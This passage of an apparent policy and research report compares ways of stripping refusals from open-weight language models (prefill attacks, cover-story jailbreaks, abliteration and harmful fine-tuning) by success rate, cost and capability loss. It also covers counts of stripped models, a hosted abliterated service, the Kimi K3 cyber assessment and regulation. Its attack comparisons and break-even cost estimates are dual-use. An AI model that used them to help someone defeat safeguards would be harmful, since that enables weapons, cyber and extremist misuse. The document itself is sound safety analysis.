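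Most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the biological questions before the team removed the safeguards, and with up to 95% afterwards. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often than the others from the start. Accuracy hardly changed when the safeguards were removed, but it rose with model size, from about 55% for the 1B model to about 85% for the 405B. If both of these models complied with 95% of requests, the measure, which is compliance rate times accuracy, would be about 0.52 for the 1B and 0.81 for the 405B.

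With refusals in place, the measure stayed below 0.05 for every Llama size except the 70B, so the largest model looked about as safe as the smallest. A developer who tested only the finished model would have missed that the measure rose with model size once refusals were removed. The gap between the results with and without refusals also widened with size in the Qwen family.

The multiplication probably understates how much more the large models know, because guessing alone gives 25% on a four-option test. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + 0.25(1 − k). A score of 55% therefore corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers, and a score of 85% to knowing 80%. By this estimate, the largest model knows twice as much as the smallest, although its score is only about one and a half times as high.

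The measure could also be too high in absolute terms, because a model may answer dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones in the test. Choosing one option out of four is also easier than writing out a procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and that two families are too few to establish a general rule.

To compare ways of removing the safeguards, they also asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the answers. Fine-tuning usually lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration left them about the same, although the team lacked the hardware to apply it to the 405B model. The multiple-choice scores showed no such difference, which suggests that fine-tuning left the models' knowledge intact but made them worse at writing answers. A hundred trivia questions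 are too few to detect a loss of two or three points, so the abliteration result is compatible with the small losses that Young found later. It is also weak evidence about performance in mathematics or programming.

### From a correct answer to real harm

A model that no longer refuses a task may still be unable to do it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites two studies from 2026 that measured both compliance and ability in computer security. When David and Gervais removed a single refusal direction, unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues asked abliterated programming models to insert security flaws into code. The models complied, but their size limited how often they succeeded. This matches the accuracy results for the Llama and Qwen models.

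Small losses of accuracy matter more in long tasks. If a procedure has ten steps that all have to be right, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it gets the whole procedure right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% per step, that falls to about 35%. Someone writing malicious code can make up for many mistakes by running it, seeing the error and asking again, but someone following laboratory instructions may wait days for a result and have no idea which step went wrong.

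Correctness is the wrong standard for some kinds of misuse. A fraudulent email only has to persuade its reader, and a small model that is poor at mathematics may write one well. The jailbreak tax on mathematics problems therefore can't show how much an attack would reduce a model's usefulness to a fraudster.

The most important measure is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. If 30% of people could complete a harmful task using a search engine and 35% could do it with an unrestricted model as well, the model adds 5 percentage points, however high the attack success rate. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether people could have got the same capability in other ways. The StrongREJECT questions are easy to research online, so a model that answers them all perfectly might save an attacker little more than an hour on each. Measuring the difference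 a model makes requires giving the same task to people with and without it. The model's refusals must be removed first, because otherwise a small difference may only mean that its safeguards worked.

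## The three methods compared by success and cost

Two studies tried both prefilling and abliteration on the same models. Kuo and colleagues found abliteration far more successful, while Struppek and colleagues found the two methods about equally successful. The teams gave the methods very different numbers of attempts, which explains much of the difference.

### One generic prefill against 96 edits

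Kuo and colleagues (May 2026) mostly studied models with added safeguards, but they also attacked an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. They used the same generic prefill for every request. For abliteration, they made 96 edited versions of the model, varying the location and strength of the edit, and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. They used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of requests answered.

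| Test set | No attack | One generic prefill | Abliteration, any of 96 edits | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| AdvBench | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| HarmBench | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |

The prefill added 4 to 7 percentage points, and abliteration added 72 to 92. Combining the attacks hardly improved on abliteration alone for this model. The combination helped more with smaller Llama models, where the BeaverTails rate rose from 68% to 80% at 1 billion parameters and from 59% to 89% at 3 billion. But on a small Qwen model, the prefill slightly lowered the success rate, both by itself and when added to abliteration.

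The table's abliteration figures combine the successes of 96 edited models, so an attacker who made a single edit would get a lower rate. Kuo and colleagues report results for fewer edits only on protected models, where ten edits chosen in advance achieved on average 85% of the full set's rate.

The 85–97% success rates come from 96 edits, but the capability test used only one, chosen in advance. After that edit, the unprotected model's score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, fell from 68.0% to 67.0%, and its answers to harmless instructions became slightly more similar to the reference answers.

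### Ready-made edits against 115 prefills

Struppek and colleagues downloaded other people's abliterated versions of three models and gave each version five attempts at every ClearHarm request, with no prefill. The table compares these results with those from prefilling the original models. For gpt-oss-120b, the prefill figures come from the set-up that skips its reasoning.

| Model | Abliterated, 5 attempts | Best prefill strategy, 5 attempts | All prefills, 115 attempts |
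|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that abliteration roughly matches prefilling when the attacker can use every strategy. Out of 179 requests, the number that succeeded differs between the two methods by five, ten and three for the three models. But the prefill attack needed 20,585 answers per model to reach these rates, compared with 895 for abliteration.

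With five attempts each, abliteration did better on all three models, although the gap on Qwen3-Next Instruct was only eight requests. Even this comparison somewhat favours prefilling, because the researchers chose the best of 23 strategies after seeing the results. But they made little effort to adapt those strategies to each model. A prefill tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8% of requests, and a modified version on 83.8%, slightly more than the abliterated model.

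### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Kuo and colleagues allowed abliteration 96 attempts at each request and prefilling 1, while Struppek and colleagues allowed abliteration 5 and prefilling 115. In each study, one method had at least 20 times as many attempts as the other, which is a large advantage under best-of-N scoring.

Struppek and colleagues also tested prefilling on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Kuo's team used. Without any attack, the model answered 93.3% of the ClearHarm requests at least once in 115 attempts, and 67.0% in the best group of five attempts. The best prefill strategy raised the five-attempt rate to 93.3%, and all the prefills together reached 98.3%. Prefilling added about 26 percentage points with five attempts but only 5 with 115, because repeated attempts without prefilling had already succeeded on most requests.

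Extra chances may also explain part of abliteration's success in the study by Kuo and colleagues. Their table compares one unedited model with 96 edited ones, so some requests may have succeeded only because they were tried more often. Giving the unedited model 96 attempts would show how many. But extra chances can't explain the whole effect, because Arditi and colleagues used one edit per model and one answer per request, and still raised success on three Qwen models from under 10% to about 80%.

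The choice of prefill also affects the success rate. Generic agreement was one of the least successful strategies that Struppek and colleagues tested, which is consistent with the low rates for a single generic prefill on Llama 3.1 8B.

The teams also used different kinds of models. Llama 3.1 8B often answers a request it first refused if the request is simply repeated, but the newer models in the abliteration comparison rarely do. In 115 plain attempts with their normal reasoning, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Thinking each answered 0.6% of the requests, or one in 179. Qwen3-Next Instruct answered 7.3%. Almost all the success against these models came from the attacks.

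Finally, the judges differed, which can have a large effect on the measured success rate. When Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration on BeaverTails questions again with another judge, success on the same unprotected model was 99.0% instead of 85%. The two experiments may also have used different questions, so the judge may not account for the whole gap.

The two judges that Struppek and colleagues used disagreed even more about Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best prefill strategy succeeded on 87.7% of requests according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other, but on 32.4% when both had to approve the same answer. Some of this model's apparent resistance to prefilling therefore depends on requiring the judges to agree.

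### Where cover stories fit

Neither of these studies tested false cover stories. The closest comparison is by Arditi and colleagues, who compared their weight edit with other teams' prompt attacks on the same models and HarmBench requests. One attack used jailbreak prompts written by people. Another used a second model to reword each request repeatedly until the target complied. Both often use invented settings or characters, but they also include other tricks, so they are only a rough substitute for cover stories.

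On the three Qwen models, the weight edit succeeded on 78–84% of requests, automated rewording on 52–58%, and the human-written prompts on 28–42%. Automated rewording needs several attempts per request, while the edited model gave one answer to each, so the edit's advantage is probably larger than the difference in these rates.

The order was different for Llama 2 with its default system prompt. On the 7B model, the edit was the most successful method, working on 22.6% of requests against 7.5% for automated rewording. Rewording did better than the edit on the larger models, with 15.0% against 6.9% on the 13B model and 7.5% against 4.4% on the 70B model. The human-written prompts almost never worked. Leaving out the system prompt made the edit far more successful, but Arditi and colleagues give no matching figures for the prompt attacks, which might also have improved.

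Separate teams tested the three methods on Llama 2 7B Chat. Vega and colleagues reported a success rate of 66% for prefilling on AdvBench, Zeng and colleagues reported more than 92% for persuasion, and Arditi and colleagues reported 79.9% for weight editing on HarmBench without the system prompt. Persuasion has the highest rate, but its figure allows up to ten attempts per request, while the weight-editing figure allows one.

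The experiments in these studies differ too much to support a firm ranking of the three methods. They do indicate that a good weight edit usually succeeds more often per attempt than a generic prefill or a ready-written prompt. Whether it also beats a well-chosen prefill depends on the model.

### What editing and fine-tuning cost

Abliteration costs very little in computing. Arditi and colleagues reported in June 2024 that editing a 70-billion-parameter model took less than $5 of it.

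Harmful fine-tuning was once much more expensive. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, October 2023) reported undoing refusal in Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters with a single graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. Afterwards, the 70B model refused about 1% of requests on two refusal tests and kept its general abilities on two other tests.

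Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that removing safety training from Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. The 8B model took five minutes and cost less than $0.50, or took half an hour on a free online service. Newer methods, including a weight edit, cut the times to about 30 minutes for the 70B model and one minute for the 8B. According to the same paper, removing safety training took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

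The fall from $200 to $2.50 only partly reflects technical progress, because both figures are upper limits, the models were different, and the $200 budget covered several of them. But the computing for harmful fine-tuning is now clearly cheap enough that cost is no longer much of a reason for an attacker to prefer abliteration.

Fine-tuning can also be cheap on a hosted service. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid a commercial model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for at most a few dollars in fees.

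These prices leave out the attacker's own time and any failed runs. One edit in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* left a Gemma model refusing at least as often as before. Trying again costs $5 or less in computing, but finding out why an edit failed may take hours and some expertise.

In the one direct comparison by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration succeeded on 99.0% of BeaverTails requests and fine-tuning on 76.6%, with the same judge and the same unprotected Llama 3.1 8B. But the fine-tuning attack was mild, since only a tenth of its 1,000 training examples were harmful. An attacker who has the weights has little reason to dilute the harmful examples, and a more determined attempt would probably have succeeded more often.

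### Skill and time

A false cover story needs the least technical skill, since the attacker only writes text. Struppek and colleagues note that prompt attacks are often easy to use once discovered, but may stop working on a new version of the model. Prefilling takes a little code on a downloaded model and is a built-in option on some hosted services. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes both prefilling and abliteration as needing minimal computing power.

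Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says that abliteration was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). According to the same report, automated software can do it in a few minutes with only brief instructions from the user.

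Schwartz's company tests the safety of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. His laptop claim is plausible only for small models. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the weights of an 8B model take up about 4 gigabytes, but those of a 70B model take up about 35 gigabytes, more memory than a cheap laptop has.

Prefilling and cover stories take less time to set up than weight editing but more time to use. An attacker may have to try several and read the answers, whereas an attacker with an edited model can usually make the request directly. Struppek and colleagues had another model write 100 of the 115 prefills for every request, and sometimes had to repeat the process because it produced invalid or duplicate ones.

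### The methods side by side

Abliteration usually does little damage to a model's ordinary abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model in each of five families, and scores in general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Some of the test's questions involve conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse, so removing refusal may affect these answers more than others.

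The table compares the three methods and harmful fine-tuning. The success rates come from different models, test sets and judges, and the prices only cover computing.

| | Prefill attack | False cover story | Abliteration | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | Little or none | Little or none | Under $5 for a 70B model (2024) | Under $200 for models up to 70B (2023); under $2.50 for a 70B model (2024) |
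| Cost per request | Writing a prefill, often several attempts | Writing a story, often several attempts | Usually one or a few ordinary requests | Usually one or a few ordinary requests |
| Computing | Enough to run the model, or a service that accepts prefills | Enough to run the model, or any hosted service | Enough to edit and run the model | Enough to train and run the model |
| Skill | A little programming | Writing | Some programming, or automated software | Running a training job and finding harmful examples |
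| Time to set up | Minutes | None | Minutes for a small model with automated software | 5 minutes for 8B, 45 for 70B (2024) |
| Success | 10–20% with one generic prefill; 75–100% with 115 prefills on newer models | 28–42% for human-written prompts and 52–58% for automated rewording, on older Qwen models | 78–84% with one attempt on older Qwen models; 78–98% with five on newer models | 77% on Llama 3.1 8B in a mild attack |
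| Capability loss | Little if the model can still reason; up to 54 points in mathematics if the prefill skips its reasoning | From almost none to 92% of the original accuracy under heavy rewording | Usually under 5 points, occasionally over 20 | Little on multiple-choice tests; ratings of written answers 10–30 points lower |

Abliteration and fine-tuning require similar resources, as do prefills and cover stories. The choice between the two pairs depends mainly on how many requests the attacker wants to make.

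### A break-even example

Suppose an edit costs $105, with $5 for computing and $100 for the attacker's time. Each attempt at a request costs 50 cents, mostly for the time spent reading the answer. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get an answer.

A cover story that works 20% of the time needs five attempts, or $2.50 per request. An edited model that works 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts, or about 63 cents. If F is the cost of the edit, c is the cost of an attempt, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success without and with the edit, the edit pays for itself after

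n = F / (c/p₁ − c/p₂) = 105 / (2.50 − 0.625) = 56 requests.

An attacker would do better to use the cover story for one question and to edit the model for several hundred.

The break-even point depends heavily on how often the alternative succeeds. A prefill that succeeds 75% of the time costs about 67 cents per request, only 4 cents more than the edited model, so the edit would take 2,520 requests to pay for itself. A lower cost per attempt also favours repeated attempts over editing. If software read the answers and each attempt cost 2 cents, the break-even point against a cover story that succeeds 20% of the time would rise from 56 requests to 1,400.

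Some requests may never succeed, however often the attacker repeats them, which favours weight editing. If this is true of one request in ten, and the attacker gives up after 20 attempts, each of these requests wastes $10. A list of 100 requests would then waste $100, almost the price of the edit.

The second is that an attack may make answers less accurate. If a heavily rewritten request yields a correct answer only half the time, the cover story costs $5 per correct answer. If the edited model's answers are all correct, the break-even point then falls from 56 requests to 24.

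### When someone else has already edited the model

Most people who want an abliterated model can download one instead of making it. WXXI News describes collections of them on Hugging Face, and Struppek and colleagues used published versions for their whole comparison.

If finding and downloading an edited model takes $5 worth of time in the invented example, the model pays for itself against the 20% cover story by the third request. So an attacker who doesn't know how to edit a model can get nearly all the benefit of abliteration for about the cost of setting up an ordinary downloaded model.

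Fine-tuned models can spread in the same way, and the files may be much smaller. *Badllama 3* describes an add-on of less than 100 megabytes that removes the safeguards from a copy of Llama 3. A 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the add-on is less than a thousandth of its size.

The downloader has to trust a stranger's work, because published versions vary in how much refusal they remove and how much damage they do, and few come with independent tests.

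### The cost of running a very large model

For the largest models, running the model can cost much more than editing it. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. Struppek and colleagues ran it compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which brings the weights to about 336 gigabytes. Storing them requires at least five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs additional memory while it runs. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 an hour per processor, five would cost $15 an hour, or $360 a day.

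The stated prices for editing only cover models with up to 70 billion parameters. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the $5 edit would cost about $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which is less than the cost of running the model for four hours. This is a rough estimate, because larger models may need a longer search for a good edit.

Rental costs make cover stories cheaper than an edited model for occasional use. An attacker can send a cover story to a hosted copy of the same model and pay only for the answers. Prefills work the same way if the service accepts them. An edited model needs a machine the attacker controls or a company willing to host it. In the earlier example, adding two hours of rental to the $5 download raises the one-off cost to $35 and the break-even point from three requests to 19.

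Rental costs are much less of an obstacle for a group. If one person hosts an edited model for $360 a day and 1,000 people use it, each person's share is 36 cents a day, and none of them needs a powerful computer.

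## What happened after release, and how developers and governments responded

NPR counted more than 6,000 abliterated models (models edited to remove refusals) on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024 (via WXXI News). People run these models on their own computers, so the original developers can't see their prompts. It is therefore much easier to count the models than to find out how people use them.

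### Counts of stripped models

About a year earlier, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had found even more models without safeguards on the same site, 11,598. The count included models whose safeguards people had removed by any method and models that never had any. Hugging Face hosted over 700,000 language models, too many to install and test, so the team used the listings to trace each model's base model and training data. If a base model doesn't refuse, a version fine-tuned on toxic text probably doesn't refuse much either. The team then tested a random sample of 84 models from its list and found that all 84 lacked safeguards, which suggests that no more than about 4% of the list is wrong.

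About three-quarters of the models were copies of other stripped models, compressed to take up less memory. One edited model can have many such copies, each with its own listing. If the same share of NPR's 6,000 models are copies, they represent only about 1,500 separate edits.

Abliteration may be replacing fine-tuning as the usual method. Lin and colleagues found 1,620 models trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data and 548 abliterated models. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those whose refusals had been removed in other ways, according to WXXI News, which cites research from a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. The two counts may use different categories, but the change would be consistent with the arrival of software that automates abliteration.

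Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 listings. The published version reports tests of 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for a group of unmodified models. Most of the modified models therefore behaved roughly as labeled, but an "uncensored" label didn't guarantee that a model would never refuse.

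### What downloads can show about use

By September 2025, the listings that Sokhansanj found had been downloaded 43.1 million times, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular model with 7 billion parameters. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because someone who rents a new machine each week may download the same model each time, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models may not have had their refusals removed.

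The most popular models in the study by Lin and colleagues were mostly original releases with weak or no safeguards, rather than models whose safeguards someone had removed. The top model had almost 20 million downloads, and the ten most popular together had about 85 million, nearly half the total for all 11,598 models. Many people presumably downloaded them for ordinary work, so the download counts are a poor measure of demand for harmful answers.

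In their listings, makers advertised about 30% of the models for sexual role-play and under 4% for offensive cybersecurity. Lin and colleagues also identified 52 websites that ran stripped models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, some of it involving child abuse, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Of 229 open-source programs that used stripped models, most were general assistants with benign purposes.

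On three underground forums, the team found 32 listings that involved these models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build an alternative to the paid criminal services. The listings are good evidence that some criminals want models with their refusals removed, but they don't show how many crimes those criminals committed with the models or whether the models helped.

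### A hosted service that sells a stripped model

Until recently, few companies hosted models with their refusals removed. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among 529 models on a large site that resells access to many providers' models. In September 2026, a start-up in Palo Alto launched an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. Customers can use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it, so they don't need the skill to edit a model or the hardware to run one.

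The company says the service is for defenders. Security teams often attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and ordinary models may refuse to help. One founder said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media. There is some demand for models that refuse less. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained when it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Some security firms see value in models stripped of refusals for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

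Critics object that the same service would help attackers. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

The argument that the service helps defenders depends on who its customers are, and the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. The company says the model won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. It also offers a filter, but customers set their own rules for it, so it can't stop a customer who wants to attack someone. With identity checks, the service could give defenders much the same help while turning away many attackers.

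A hosted service is easier to control than a model file, because a government could require the company to keep records and close accounts. But if the service shut down, its customers could still go elsewhere to download a model whose refusals had been removed.

The company also says the edit left the model's reasoning and coding unchanged. That is plausible, since most of the edits Young tested caused little loss. But a few caused large losses, so the claim needs testing on this model.

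### Stripped models in the terrorism pilot

The pilot by Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, including two abliterated ones that complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each of those two gave about 90 answers, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 81% to 94% and 96% to 100%. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals.

Removing refusals makes the most difference on subjects where unmodified models refuse most. In the pilot, unmodified models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. On those three subjects, someone could often get an answer from an unmodified model, even without a false cover story about research. Two unmodified Mistral models ranked at the bottom, alongside the models whose refusals had been removed.

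Tech Against Terrorism says that around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. It gives no separate figure for the two models with their refusals removed, so their high compliance doesn't show how much they would have added to an attacker's abilities.

### Recorded attacks

The organisation also tracks real incidents. By July 2026, it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which someone had used AI for practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths, though these deaths might have happened without AI.

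Tech Against Terrorism doesn't attribute any of these cases to an open-weight model with its refusals removed in its announcement. In the closest example from WXXI News, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The claim is unverified, and "uncensored" could describe several kinds of model. WXXI News also reports that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots that still had their safeguards.

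The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attackers don't use stripped models. A hosted provider may have logs that police can request, but investigators can identify a model on someone's laptop only if they find the laptop and recognise what is on it. If one attacker in ten used a stripped model and investigators identified it half the time, each case would have a 5% chance of revealing one, and the chance of 30 independent cases revealing none would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If half the attackers used one, that chance would be only about 0.02%. On these assumptions, the absence of a confirmed case would be strong evidence against widespread use but not against occasional use.

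### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Attackers have less reason to remove refusals if the original model rarely refuses. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

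Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations. For tasks like these, an attacker would have gained little by waiting for the weights and editing them to remove refusals. But public weights let attackers run the model where no company can monitor them.

The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

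The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts gives an imprecise estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40%. If the true rate is 10%, 22 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating a real attack is riskier, because each failed attempt may alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

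UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the comparison shows what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3 was clearly less capable than the leading closed models, but an attacker who couldn't get past those models' safeguards might still have gained a lot from it.

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Running it would cost at least $54 an hour, on the same assumptions as for DeepSeek-R1. A company could spread that cost over many customers, as the hosted service for GLM-5.3 can.

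### Worst-case testing before release

A developer that expects people to remove a model's refusals can test what the model will do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and also added the biology and cybersecurity training described earlier, because an attacker could do that too.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but not substantially. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

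Testing a model with its safeguards removed is a much better basis for a decision than the refusal rate of the finished model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the largest Llama model they tested looked about as safe as the smallest until they removed the safeguards. Their method is cheaper than one that also tries to add new skills, but it could miss the danger from an attacker with the money to train the model further.

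The worst result a developer finds is only a lower limit on what attackers could achieve. Someone may later discover a better training method or connect the model to better tools, and the developer can't withdraw the released weights. OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than most attackers, which makes its estimate more convincing for the methods available in 2025. A small company with a few days for testing would have a weaker basis for the same conclusion.

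OpenAI also set its own risk levels and made the final decision itself. Another developer could run the same test, get a worse result and still release the weights, unless its own policy or the law prevented it.

### Rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In August 2026, the US government introduced a framework that lets the largest developers voluntarily submit new models for a safety check before release. According to Gizmodo, open-source models are exempt, and no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. A check before release matters most for open-source models, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

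The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must still test them against attacks, and assess and reduce the risks, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this category. It sets no minimum standard for how well refusals must survive weight editing.

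The UK has no general AI law. AISI can test models and publish the results, as it did with Kimi K3, but it can't block a release. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that AISI's technical credibility is the UK's best means of influence. That influence works only if developers listen. Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment.

### Restricting or staging release

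*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank CFG, argues that developers should release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. It proposes tiers of openness based on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. AISI and similar institutes would set the risk thresholds and describe how to test for them.

The main argument for this approach is that release can't be undone. Delaying a safe model by six months loses six months of its benefits, but a dangerous model, once published, may cause harm for as long as people keep copies. Letting outsiders use a hosted version before release would also give them time to find problems. For Kimi K3, that stage lasted 11 days, and more than half of it had passed by the time the institutes reported.

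A tiered system needs many developers to take part because, as CFG points out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In 2025, Anthropic said that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a model that did better on some combined tests of general ability. Those tests don't measure weapons risk, so they can't show that the DeepSeek model was as dangerous. Still, the example shows that one cautious developer can achieve little alone. Rules in the US or Europe would have the same weakness if developers elsewhere kept publishing comparable models.

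### Duties on the sites that host models

Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models. It wants action on how models are tested and distributed, and it asks governments to track the circulation of abliterated models as a national security concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes, according to WXXI News.

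When Lin and colleagues counted the stripped models, Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as unsuitable for some audiences and relied on users to report violations. The researchers think hosts should look for such models themselves. Hosts could have a large effect with fairly little effort, because models from the 20 most popular accounts made up 85.8% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked.

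Removing models from the largest site would mainly stop casual users. A third of the stripped models Lin and colleagues found were already on at least one of five other hosting sites. The developer of one abliteration tool told NPR he was working to keep the tool accessible if hosts removed the edited models. Someone with that tool and the original weights can make a new edited version in minutes.

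Lin and colleagues also want companies that rent out computers for training to check what their customers train on. Such checks could catch some harmful fine-tuning but would miss abliteration, which involves no training.

Developers can also cite their licences to demand the removal of edited models. According to AI-Radar, a small technology site, Meta sent a legal notice in 2026 to a project that makes abliteration software, and the project removed its edited Llama models from the sites it controlled. But somebody has to find each copy, and an anonymous uploader can post it again.

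Hosts would also have to decide which models to remove. Police may use stripped models to simulate attacks, and security companies use them for research. A host could ask users to prove their identity before downloading one, which would preserve some legitimate uses but end the anonymity that other users value.

### Added risk and the benefits of openness

Opponents of restrictions argue that governments should judge a release only by the risk it adds to what people can already do. The developer of the abliteration tool compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use. If the same information is easy to find, restricting a model does little to prevent harm and takes away something useful. He also fears that restrictions would leave only powerful people with access to unrestricted models.

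Open-weight models have benefits, though these are hard to measure. Companies can run the models privately and adapt them to their needs, and researchers can study their internal activity, as the experiments on refusal directions required. Chatham House argues that a UK ban on Chinese open-weight models would fall hardest on firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American developers. It cites an investment firm's estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. CFG, which favours more caution, also expects economic benefits but acknowledges that few studies have examined them.

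If B is the benefit of releasing a model, H₁ the expected harm with the release and H₀ the expected harm without it, the case for release is that

B > H₁ − H₀.

How much Kimi K3 helps an attacker depends on what they would use otherwise. It adds little over a leading closed model with its safeguards off, but quite a lot over another open-weight model, since it got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack. Most attackers can't switch off a closed model's safeguards, so the comparison with open-weight models is more relevant to them.

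Judging each release separately can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose 30% of people can complete a harmful task with existing tools, and each new model adds 2 percentage points. No single release looks important, but after ten the figure is 50%. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in a particular year.

The argument that a model adds little risk is strongest where the harmful information is already easy to find and the model adds little skill. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a model that can carry out an attack by itself does more than supply information.

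## Tests of safeguards meant to survive open release

Developers who want a safeguard to last after release can train a model so its refusals are harder to remove, or keep hazardous knowledge out of the model.

### What each approach leaves in the weights

A model with reinforced refusals still contains everything it learned in pretraining, so an attacker can recover hazardous knowledge by finding one way of changing the weights, the prompt or the start of the answer that the developer didn't anticipate. If the model never learned the hazardous material, removing its refusals can't reveal it. The attacker has to teach the model the material or supply it some other way.

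Unlearning tries to erase knowledge after pretraining, but so far it has worked more like reinforced refusal. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which prompt attacks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored the supposedly erased ability at negligible cost.

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing them too expensive or difficult for most attackers.

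### Longer refusals and simulated abliteration

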